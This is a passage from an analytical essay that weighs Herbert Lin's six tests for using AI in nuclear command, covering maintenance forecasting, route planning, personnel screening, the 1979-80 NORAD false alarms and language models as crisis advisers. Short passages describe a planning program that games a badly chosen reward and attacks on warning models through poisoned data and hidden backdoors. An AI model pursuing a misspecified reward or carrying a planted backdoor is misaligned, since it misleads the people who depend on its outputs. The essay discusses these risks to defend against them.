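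An example with invented numbers shows how this method differs from counting. Suppose a program fabricates threat data once in ten years, backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100, officers miss it 1 time in 100, and leaders act on it 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000,000, so this one kind of fault would account for all the risk the ceiling allows. If officers trust the program so much that they miss the error half the time, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000. Under this method, a good commercial track record could not offset that increase.

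The best defence of Lin's yes-or-no checklist is that it doesn't require estimates of risk, and nobody has reliable ones. Saltini and Pan concede that techniques for quantifying risk deal poorly with human and organisational failings, and that governments may find it impossible to quantify the risk with confidence. Some eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons is also too short to confirm a rate of one accident in ten million years.

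A veto would fix much of the counting problem with few drawbacks. A use with high stakes and no remedy should be rejected no matter how many other tests it passes. The veto would rule out the lock-checking program unless engineers had another way to catch the flaws it missed. It would also rule out decision-making and force direction as Lin scores them. He already has something like a veto, since he dismisses AI launch decisions before applying any test and writes that a narrow set of uses "should be avoided at all costs".

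Lin's tests also don't compare the AI with whatever it would replace. A program that passes only two of them might still make fewer mistakes than the tired officer or the decades-old software now doing the job. Saltini and Pan would hold every command system to the same standard, whether it relies on floppy disks or the most advanced AI.

How much the comparison matters depends on how safe the present arrangements are. Horowitz connects this to normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex and tightly linked ways. He writes that people who think the world avoided accidental nuclear war mostly by luck can regard AI as inherently risky because it adds complexity. Those who credit planning and training may find the risk more manageable. But a belief in luck can also support the opposite conclusion, because a system that has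 merely been lucky is more dangerous than its record suggests, and there is more to gain from improving it.

Lin could reply that his tests at least show where a comparison is possible. If a task has a clear ground truth, engineers can give the same cases to the program and to the staff and count each one's errors, but they can't do this when the task is judging a foreign leader's intentions in a crisis.

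Judging uses one at a time also misses the connections between them. Shanahan warns that once several AI models feed into one another, a seemingly minor error in one could have disproportionate consequences elsewhere. A program that drafts routine intelligence assessments might pass all six tests alone, but the stakes are no longer low once one of its assessments goes into a briefing on nuclear options.

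Lin's later remarks strengthen this objection. In Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), a podcast interview, he calls AI an "architectural" technology. He compares it to the assembly line and the standard shipping container, which changed industry by organising existing equipment in a new way. If AI is valuable because it coordinates other things, the most valuable uses will often be the hardest to separate from the system around them. Lin also says that no one person understands a large, complex system. People cope by grouping its parts into larger chunks and leaving out details that seem unimportant, but some of those details turn out to matter. A list of six yes-or-no answers could also leave out details that matter.

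Lin recognises the problem. His principle about nuclear posture reflects it, and he concludes in the slides that nuclear command "cannot be isolated from AI failures elsewhere". But he never builds this into the tests. One way would be to score each use by the most dangerous decision its output could influence, which would require officials to know where the output goes. Shanahan recommends that American leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This would help officials trace the output.

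It also matters who does the scoring. Lin notes in the slides that policymakers should manage much of the AI in nuclear forces, but that it is more likely to enter through individual programmes, whose managers have reasons to score generously. In the interview with Texas National Security Review, he describes a defence bureaucracy that rewards optimism and where "nobody gets praised by his boss for revealing problems". He adds that rational analysis affects decisions on big programmes only at the margin. If he is right, a checklist may have little effect. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would rely on the Pentagon's nuclear policy office and STRATCOM, among others, to ensure that the military adopts AI responsibly. That would involve people from outside the individual programme, although STRATCOM is also a customer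 for these systems.

Lin generally answers such criticism by saying that rough guidance is better than a blanket verdict. He argues that nobody can assess the risk of AI across the whole nuclear enterprise at once, and writes that "the checklist starts a discussion; it does not end it". Besides acceptable and reckless uses, he allows for a third group that nobody yet knows enough about. This is a fair defence of the tests as a list of things to find out before buying a system, but a weaker defence of the totals, because an official who sees "5" beside planning may feel that the discussion is over.

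### If Lin is wrong about machine learning

Lin's caution in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* rests on several premises about machine learning. He writes that people generally cannot understand how advanced models work internally. He describes machine learning as fundamentally statistical, able to find correlations but not to explain causes. He also thinks it can only reorganise or reinterpret what people already know. Progress in AI has weakened all three, though not equally.

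The claim about opacity is now too strong, but it still holds in the most important case. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, can find patterns inside language models that correspond to particular concepts, and can change what a model writes by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. These methods explain parts of a model's behaviour, but they do not yet let a duty officer reliably find out why a program has reported an attack within the few minutes available.

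Lin's claim that machine learning can do nothing that statistics cannot conflates how a model learns with what it can do afterwards. Developers train models by fitting numbers to data, but an AI agent can then run an experiment, changing one thing at a time and observing the result, which is how people often establish causes. Lin leaves room for this, since he says only that machine learning cannot explain causes "without the use of other techniques". Experiments could help an agent find out why a missile part keeps failing, but they are much less help in a nuclear crisis because nobody can repeat the crisis.

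Lin's premise about novelty has become the least convincing. AI systems now do original mathematical research, and it is hard to call their proofs a mere reorganisation of existing knowledge unless human proofs are too. His argument is stronger for facts about the world. A program can derive a proof from assumptions it already has, but it cannot establish that a missile has left its silo without some observation. His example is the false alarm of November 1979, when a realistic training tape got into an American warning computer and only information from outside the system could show that the alarm was false.

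Lin goes too far when he extends this pessimism to computation. In the Texas National Security Review interview, he argues that each added sensor makes the data so much harder to combine that faster computers will never catch up. He supposes, using numbers he admits he made up, that two more sensors would quadruple the time required. At that rate, nobody could combine data from 300 sensors, but NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300. His argument may hold for exact solutions, but a military can often make do with approximate ones.

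Most of the tests would still be useful even if all three premises were false. Low stakes, an off switch and a remedy are worth having with any system that sometimes fails, whatever the cause, including conventional software and committees of officers. A commercial counterpart helps because it provides a track record, which is just as important for a more capable model.

The tests for ground truth and review time would change more. If models could reliably explain causes, people could check some assessments they now take on trust. Intent would remain difficult to check, because a foreign leader may hide it or may not have decided. If engineers could read a model's reasoning, officers might need less time to check its conclusions. But more capable models could also make review slower. A planner can check a list of spare parts in an hour but might need months to understand a war plan that no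 human would have thought of.

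## Maintenance, planning and personnel checks: the lower-risk uses

Most writers on nuclear AI accept predictive maintenance, which forecasts part failures, as a first use. It does well on Lin's tests, as does planning missile routes before a war. Lin also suggests using AI to check the people who handle nuclear weapons, but this does much worse on his tests.

### Forecasting which part will fail

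A mechanic can replace a part at fixed intervals, repair it after it breaks, or replace it when the evidence suggests it will soon fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, uses the example of a tyre. A fixed schedule might call for a new one every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive program uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when that tyre will wear out. Airlines already use predictive maintenance, and one claims that more than 95 per cent of its program's maintenance prompts are valid.

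The US Air Force uses two kinds of model for maintenance, according to *PANDA*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's web page about its main maintenance software. One learns from records of past failures to estimate the risk that a pump of a given age and history will fail. The other learns from sensor data to detect when a component's performance starts to decline.

To train such a model, engineers typically collect many snapshots of components' readings and repair histories. They label each snapshot according to whether the component failed soon afterwards, say within 50 flying hours. The trained model estimates how likely a component is to fail soon, and engineers test it on components left out of the training data. Someone must then decide what probability justifies a repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing a healthy pump wastes $10,000 and an unexpected failure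 costs an extra $90,000. Replacing the pump saves money on average once the chance of failure exceeds 10 per cent, because at that point the expected cost of waiting (0.1 × $90,000) equals the expected waste from replacing (0.9 × $10,000).

PANDA became the Air Force's official system for this work in 2023. Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* reports that it covered 16 types of aircraft and routinely generated more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts. Officials told GAO that predictive maintenance had saved about $5 million in two years on ten B-1 bombers, which no longer carry nuclear weapons, and had eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled repairs on eight C-5 cargo aircraft. These gains are modest and are the officials' own estimates. GAO found in 2022 that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts and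 mostly had no way to measure the results. The Air Force expected to have measures in place by December 2025, but GAO had received no update by January 2026.

Nuclear missiles are further behind. BigDATAwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022) reported that the command in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles would use AI to make both more reliable. The Air Force must keep 400 Minuteman III missiles ready to launch, but four years later their data was still scattered across about 60 disconnected systems, some of them local hard drives, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). In July 2026, after earlier attempts to bring the data together had failed, the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent that could do it. The agent would have no stated role in launching missiles.

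Even tidy records might not give a model enough to learn from. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested whether machine learning could forecast which spare parts a unit of A-10C attack aircraft would need to support itself for 30 days. Their models beat the Air Force's existing method, which assumes that failures follow a set probability distribution. But the existing method did almost as well once they updated it with data, so much of the gain did not depend on AI. They also concluded that AI could not estimate truly rare failures, and they doubted that peacetime records would adequately predict wartime needs.

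The problem is worse for missiles. If a part fails once in 1,000 years of service, a fleet of 400 missiles will have about four failures in a decade, which is too few to train a model on. An aircraft also generates new sensor data on every flight, while a missile sits in its silo and its engines fire only once. Good maintenance can also hide evidence. When mechanics replace a part early, they can inspect it for wear, but nobody learns whether it would have failed. Scheduled overhauls have the same effect, and Hill Air Force Base's *Programmed Depot Maintenance* gives eight years as the standard interval for Minuteman launch sites.

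An accurate forecast of when a part will fail is also of little use without a spare. According to Air University's *Overcoming the Nuclear Enterprise Sustainment Crisis*, the three Minuteman wings complain that many components no longer have a supplier.

Lin's view that maintenance errors do little harm is reasonable if the program can only add repairs to the existing schedule, because mechanics would have missed the same failures without it. The risk is greater if the program can postpone scheduled work, because one flaw in the model could then leave the same worn part in hundreds of missiles, and commanders might not find out until they tried to launch them. The Navy's 2022 rules on predictive maintenance for ships and submarines allow exclusions for ballistic missile systems.

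### Planning routes before a war

A cruise missile can fly low for hundreds of miles, and planners want a path that avoids air defences without using too much fuel. Route software divides the map into small sections, scores each one on factors such as the chance that defenders will shoot the missile down there, and searches for the best path to the target. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through is the product of the chances of surviving each section. A route through three sections with a 10 per cent risk in each gives 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A route through one section with a 20 per cent risk and another with 5 per cent is safer, even though it crosses the most dangerous section, because it gives 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent.

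Checking a route is much easier than finding the best one among millions. A planner can recalculate the fuel and risk, compare the proposed route with one drawn by an experienced officer, and fly it in a simulator. Conventional optimisation software can do much of the search, so the case for using a learned model depends on evidence that it does better.

These checks confirm the calculation but not the map of enemy radars, which planners can fully test only in a war. They may also miss a badly chosen goal. Some planning programs learn by trial and error in a simulator, where designers reward them for good results. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) warns that the choice of reward can change a program's behaviour drastically, often in unexpected ways. For example, a program rewarded only for avoiding detection might send a missile across a neutral country.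 *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues), a later volume in the same RAND series, adds that people unfamiliar with the field might not recognise such behaviour as undesirable. Planners with months to spare can at least ask someone who knows the field to review the route.

### Checking the people

Lin also suggests, more unusually, that AI could strengthen human control by helping to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. The United States already tries to keep such people out through its Personnel Reliability Program, which covers missile crews, bomber pilots, many technicians and guards, and the people who handle launch codes.

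The Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires a certifying official to judge each candidate's reliability. The official reviews a security investigation, the personnel file and a medical screening, then interviews the candidate. Evaluation continues for as long as the person does the job. Members must report worrying behaviour in themselves and each other, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a yearly drug test for military members.

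Six conditions disqualify a person automatically:

- failing treatment for an alcohol disorder, or refusing to take part in it
- a severe substance use disorder
- involvement in making or selling illegal drugs
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks
- loss of a security clearance
- loss of the certifying official's confidence

Officials can use their judgement on other grounds, which include debt, unexplained wealth, criminal conduct, emotional disorders, sexual harassment and misuse of computers. An official may excuse money trouble that followed a divorce, for instance, but should closely examine debts linked to gambling. The official can suspend a person for three months at a time, up to a total of one year, or begin permanent removal, which a second official must review.

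Lin proposes software that would examine information about each person as it arrives and flag items for a human to review. It might connect reports of an arrest, a missed loan payment and repeated lateness that had gone to different offices. Simple rules could catch the arrest, while a machine-learning model could look for combinations that preceded trouble in the past. Lin cites a 2019 news report that AI was already helping to evaluate 1.1 million security clearance holders.

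But this use fails Lin's ground-truth test, because there is no independent fact to check a judgement of someone's reliability against. The manual bases the final decision on the official's "overall common sense judgment", so a model trained on past removals would learn to predict what officials decided, including any prejudices, rather than who is dangerous. Sabotage by insiders is too rare to train a model on, and its rarity also means that most warnings of it would be false alarms.

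Software that combined records could also undo a protection in the current program. A member who has suffered a sexual assault may report it confidentially. If the assault affects their fitness for duty, a medical officer can recommend suspension without telling the certifying official why. Software that matched medical appointments with duty records might reveal the reason. Members who feared this might avoid treatment or stop reporting their own problems, and the program depends heavily on such reports.

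Wrongly flagging someone does little harm if the official investigates before acting. But if a faulty update flagged dozens of crew members and officials suspended them all as a precaution, a missile wing could run short of certified people, which would harm the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Missing a real case threatens the "never" half, particularly if officials start to treat the absence of a flag as proof of reliability. The safest version would sort events that people can check, such as arrests, and would not give anyone an overall reliability score.

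### Recognising authorised people by how they walk

Lin also suggests that AI could confirm the identity of people who seek physical access to weapons. Guards now check entry lists and passes. A gait-recognition system would also record a person's stride, convert it into numbers and compare them with earlier recordings of the same person. The system would accept the person if the match scored above a threshold. Other systems identify people by different habits, such as typing rhythm, and banks use similar methods against fraud.

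A person's identity, unlike their reliability, can be clearly established, so engineers can measure how often an identity check is wrong. As in missile warning, they must trade "always" against "never", because a stricter threshold admits fewer impostors but turns away more authorised people.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives no error rates for gait recognition. Rates measured in calm conditions might not hold in a crisis, when people may run, carry heavy equipment, wear protective suits or limp from an injury. If the system wrongly refused 1 person in 100 on a normal day and 1 in 10 in an emergency, when delay matters most, the chance that it refused at least one member of a two-person crew would rise from about 2 per cent to 19 per cent.

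A guard with the authority to overrule the system would remove most of this danger. An impostor could still try to deceive the guard, but that risk already exists. It therefore makes more sense for a mismatch to alert the guard than to lock the door.

### Does experience with easy uses help with dangerous ones?

Lin argues that low-stakes uses let a military gain experience and improve its systems before it tries anything more dangerous. Two trials aboard the destroyer USS Mason offer some evidence. Navy officials told GAO that the crew at first did not act on a program's maintenance prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For the second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts.

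This partly supports Lin. The crew had good reason to be sceptical, and engineers had a chance to fix the errors before anyone relied on the program. But the officials treated a higher rate of action as progress, and by that measure a crew that obeyed every prompt without thinking would be a complete success. The coaching may also have contributed as much to the higher rate as the better algorithms did. A more useful measure would be how often the crew followed good prompts and rejected bad ones.

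A military learns from maintenance projects how to clean data, test software and write contracts, which should help with any later system. It learns little about how a model would perform in missile warning, where the data include no real attacks. Confidence in AI may carry over more easily than knowledge. Because the mechanics who learn to trust a parts forecast are not the officers who would assess a warning, that confidence would probably have to spread through commanders and budget officials who remember that AI worked last time.

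There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, but plans already include small steps from one use to the next. Hardin describes PANDA as expandable to missiles. Breaking Defense reports that the Minuteman agent would begin with unclassified data and might later handle secret data. Because each step is reasonable, Depp and Scharre's "creeping automation" would be hard to notice. Predictive maintenance is worth adopting for its own sake, but it will prepare a military for riskier uses only if the services record its errors and assess each new use from scratch.

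### How the four uses score

| Lin's test | Predictive maintenance | Route planning before a war | Flagging personnel for review | Access by gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes, if it only adds repairs | Partly, since errors may stay hidden until a war | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Time for review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in a crisis |
| Ground truth | Yes, except for rare failures | Yes for the calculation, no for enemy defences | No | Yes |
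| Separable | Yes, if scheduled overhauls continue | Yes | Yes | Only if guards remain |
| Remedy | Yes | Yes, until launch | For a wrong suspension, but not for a missed insider | Only if guards can overrule it |

Gait recognition clearly meets only two of the tests if it controls the door by itself, but four if it only advises a guard. Flagging personnel also clearly meets two, but redesigning it would not supply the ground truth it lacks.

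## Early warning: the false alarm of November 1979

Missile warning leaves far less time for checking than maintenance or route planning, and its mistakes could start a nuclear war. One of the best-documented mistakes happened on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's computers showed a huge Soviet attack that did not exist. Lin argues that an AI system would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real.

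### Six minutes at NORAD

In 1979 NORAD tested new software on the same computers that handled live warnings. It had asked for a separate test computer but could not get the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. On 9 November a simulated attack from one of these tests appeared on the live warning display. The fullest official account from the time is a report to President Jimmy Carter by his defence secretary, Harold Brown, which Odom (1979) passed on in a White House memo, *NORAD False Alarm*.

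Officers at NORAD saw a mass raid on their display, and nothing immediately identified it as a simulation. A later summary by the National Security Archive puts the raid at 1,400 missiles, and Brown mentioned more than 200 from submarines. NORAD's computers passed such warnings on automatically, so the attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles.

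Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had found signs that the warning was false. They received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and the two did not match. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Officers at NORAD began to notice similar inconsistencies after about a minute.

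The military took precautions in the meantime. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the middle of three levels, which brings in senior commanders but not the president. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without him on board. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference concluded that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts the time until NORAD's formal assessment, and adds that the test data ran for three minutes.

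Some retellings are more alarming. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nuclear forces had done neither. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president. In another well-known account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive placed that call in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, since another NORAD fault set off warnings at about 2.26 a.m. that day.

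The cause is also less certain than the usual story suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that Lin cites, says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" version a distortion, because the simulation was part of a software test and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article published by the US military, that testers used the live system to run a simulation meant for an offline backup. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

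The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, which Petrov dismissed, came from the sensors themselves, when warning satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of missiles. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm for him than for the Americans in 1979, because missiles from the United States would have needed several minutes to come into radar range. He relied more on his belief that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the five the system reported. That reasoning would have failed in 1979, because the simulation showed exactly the kind of attack American officers had practised for.

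### Would an AI system have believed the tape?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines an AI system that combines all the sensor data and determines whether an attack is under way. A realistic training tape, by definition, supplies all the data a real attack would produce. A program that receives only those data cannot tell the tape from a real attack, so someone has to check other evidence. Lin worries that the program would instead give national leaders false confidence.

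The logic is sound, but it does not fit the events of 1979 very well. The false data were in NORAD's computer. The sensors showed no attack, so the officers did not have to look beyond them. A fusion program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received no sign of a launch, and if it had also received NORAD's display, it would have had an obvious conflict between the two to report. Only a program that depended on NORAD's processed data would have made the mistake Lin describes.

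His argument works better against a simulation that enters further up the chain, where it could corrupt the direct feeds as well. Something like this happened on 6 March 1980, when a satellite ground station in Australia transmitted test data as real during a planned test. A switch was in the wrong position, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The error did little harm because NORAD had told all the users about the test 72 hours in advance, warning lights were on in its command centre, and everyone was on an open telephone line. A day earlier, a computer at a radar site that was not yet in service had mistaken a simulated target for a real one, and officers quickly dismissed that report too.

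Engineers could give an AI system the same information: the test schedule, the position of each switch and the raw data from every sensor. That would answer much of Lin's objection, although a schedule helps only if the error happens during a test listed on it.

Training a program to recognise drills from their data is a worse idea. Exercise designers aim for realism, so the data from a good drill should look much like the data from a real attack. The program might learn an accidental feature, such as a habit of starting exercises on the hour, and then dismiss a real attack that began at noon. An enemy who discovered the habit could exploit it. A digital signature on every live message would separate tests from real data more reliably, without AI.

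A signature could still miss a fault inside the live equipment. In June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD twice caused false warnings. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. SAC bomber crews started their engines. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, officers rejected the warning of 3 June within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

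A program could make all three comparisons in well under a second, but it need not be a learned model. NORAD's own repairs were simpler still. NORAD changed the format of the test messages and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. After the 1979 alarm it also built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Smith describes a military unit, created in 1980, that keeps test data away from live systems in about 150 exercises and tests a year. By the unit's own account, there has been no such incident since.

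### Why nearly every alarm is false

Removing one cause of false alarms leaves many others. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, held because a sensor had picked up something harmless or because staff had changed its settings. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Officers took four cases to a threat assessment conference and none to a missile attack conference. None of these cases was an attack, which is why warning is so difficult even with very good equipment.

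An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose sensors record 10,000 events a year that might be missiles, and the warning software wrongly calls 1 in 10,000 of them an attack. It will produce one false alarm a year on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the software would detect 99 per cent of attacks. The expected number of true alarms is then 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099 a year. The share of alarms that are real is:

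0.00099 ÷ (1 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.1 per cent

This software would be 99.99 per cent accurate on harmless events, but about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would still be false. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to one every ten years, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to about 1 per cent.

A second sensor can help much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The two-sensor systems in the table raise an alarm only when both sensors report an attack, and each sensor performs as well as the original.

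| Illustrative system | False alarms | Attacks detected | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 a year | 99% | 0.1% |
| One sensor, with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 10 years | 99% | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 1 in 10,000 years | 98% | 91% |
| Two sensors, with 1 in 10 false alarms affecting both | 1 in 10 years | 98% | 1% |

If only a tenth of the first sensor's errors also affect the second, nearly all the benefit disappears. The system is then no better than a single sensor improved tenfold, and it misses slightly more attacks.

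American practice requires two kinds of sensor, not just two sensors, and a false alarm on 3 October 1979 shows why. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Another radar might have made the same error, but a satellite that detects the heat of a burning engine would not have, because the rocket's engine had long since burned out.

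Sensor fusion can use this independence or destroy it. If separate programs interpret the radar and satellite data and a third compares their results, a flaw in one program should show up as a disagreement. A single model that interprets all the data would lose that check. The most useful fact the officers had in 1979 was that two sources conflicted, and a screen showing only "attack, 97 per cent" would have hidden it.

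The calculation also depends on how likely an attack seems beforehand. If a grave crisis raised the yearly chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, an alarm from the original single sensor would be real about 9 per cent of the time. The sensor would produce as many false alarms as before, but officers would have more reason to believe each one. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

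### What AI could add to missile warning

Lin accepts that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, and other writers expect more specific benefits. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for readings that suggest a broken sensor. Checking for broken sensors seems especially useful because many past alarms came from faulty equipment.

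Better software could also reduce missed attacks. Hart and Goldwater describe a constant struggle to keep the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping officers with detections of natural heat sources. A program that separated missiles from background heat more accurately would let engineers raise the sensitivity without adding false alarms. The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the June 1980 data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Software that set the stray data aside and kept monitoring the sensors might help.

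A model's obvious weakness would be its training data, which would have to come from simulations because there is no real attack to learn from. The false data of November 1979 also came from a simulated attack, so a model trained this way would probably mistake them for a real one, unless its designers also taught it to check where the data came from.

An adversary can also exploit a learned model in ways that would not work on a radar operator. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns of corrupted training data, misleading inputs and tampered code that contains hidden "backdoors". An enemy planning a first strike would want the model to overlook missiles, while a third party hoping to start a war would want it to report missiles that were not there. Independent sensors make both harder because the attacker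 has to deceive each of them consistently, but combining their data in a single model gives the attacker one target again.

False confidence in the software may be the greatest danger, and it can grow as the software improves. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is roughly the number of false alarms a year multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. If AI cuts the number of false alarms tenfold but its reputation makes leaders ten times as likely to act on each one, the risk stays the same. Officers would also lose practice. If a false alarm occurred only once every ten years, many would finish a posting without seeing one, whereas officers in 1979 evaluated a possible threat more than once a week.

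Agahi reports that in 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. She thinks its effect on nuclear security will depend on how reliable it is and on safeguards that keep it in a supporting role. She also doubts that a program able to detect a launch would understand enough about the political situation to judge whether the launch was a threat.

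The Federation of American Scientists proposal is more concrete about safeguards. The Pentagon would test AI systems together with their operators, including operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage mock attacks on both. The November 1979 false alarm would be a good basis for one exercise. Testers could feed a realistic simulated attack into the processed data on a closed copy of the system, while the direct sensor feeds showed no attack, and measure how long crews took to notice, with and without the AI. If the crews with AI were slower, the military would have a strong reason not to install it. Even a good result would cover only the faults that the testers had thought of, and GAO wrote of the falling rocket and similar cases that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

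### Launch on warning and missiles in silos

The danger of a false alarm depends on how a state plans to respond. An enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a large first strike could destroy many of the missiles. A government that wants to be sure of using them has to launch before the incoming warheads arrive, within half an hour or less, and it cannot recall the missiles if the warning turns out to be wrong. If it is willing to wait instead, it will find out within about half an hour whether the attack is real, because warheads will either explode or not.

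Lin's principle about nuclear posture is the most relevant to this false alarm. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that getting rid of silo-based missiles would "obviously" reduce the danger of false warnings, though he does not say whether the United States should get rid of them. Removing them would also weaken the case for faster warning software, since a leader who has no need to hurry gains little from a few extra minutes.

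Wright argued in 2015 for the smaller step of keeping the missiles but removing from American war plans the options to launch them on warning. The main argument for those options is that they deter a surprise attack. Wright replied that even if Russia destroyed all 450 silo missiles the United States then had, about 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles would remain, and he found it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. Officials also worried that taking missiles off alert could lead to a dangerous race to restore them to readiness in a crisis. He answered that there would be no such race if the plans no longer included launching on warning.

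His argument is strong as long as the submarines stay hidden and orders can reach them. The second condition is harder to guarantee. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. A president might feel pressure to decide before that happened, even if the country had no missiles in silos. Ending launch on warning would remove the most dangerous reason for haste, but a government would also need command links that survive the first strike.

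Not everyone agrees that false alarms are dangerous enough to justify such changes. A commentator in Warrior Maven, a defence news outlet, calls claims of near misses "greatly exaggerated" and points out that officers had never convened a missile attack conference. Brown likewise told Carter that the system corrected its errors before they could spread. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the record, officers caught every one of these errors, but they did so in peacetime, with working sensors and no real missiles in the sky to confuse them, so this is weak evidence that they would do the same in a crisis.

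A false alarm would carry some risk even for a state that has given up launch on warning, because it might still send up bombers or command aircraft, and a rival might see them. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers could react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, and a US defence official would not rule it out.

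### Two designs and the six tests

The table applies Lin's tests to two possible designs for missile-warning software. One compares the sensors and alerts officers to faults and conflicting readings. The other combines all the data and gives a single verdict on whether an attack is under way.

| Lin's test | Flagging faults and conflicts | Single verdict on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Partly, since a wrong flag could cast doubt on a real attack | No |
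| Commercial counterpart | Yes, in monitoring industrial equipment | Only for combining the data |
| Time for review | A few minutes | A few minutes, with more to check |
| Ground truth | Yes, engineers can inspect the sensor | Yes in principle, but with no real attacks to test against |
| Separable | Yes | Only if officers keep the direct sensor feeds and practise with them |
| Remedy | Yes, a call to the radar site | None after a launch on warning |

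The first design does clearly better, and it would have helped in both 1979 and 1980. The second would do better in a state that did not launch on warning, because officers would have more time to review the system's assessment and correct a mistake before anyone fired a missile. The results of two of Lin's six tests therefore depend on the state's war plans as much as on its software.

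## Language models as crisis advisers

Military staffs estimate what an enemy leader will do next from intelligence, past behaviour and argument. They have no instrument that measures it, whereas an officer who doubts a missile warning can call the radar site. Some analysts want language models to help staffs with these estimates, as a form of decision support that would describe how a crisis might develop or suggest a response.

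### What supporters hope to gain

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. But Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a war might escalate. In his example, American planners at war with China consider destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. A model supplied with Chinese aims, forces and leaders' profiles might estimate these reactions:

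- a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20 per cent chance of no response
- a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam
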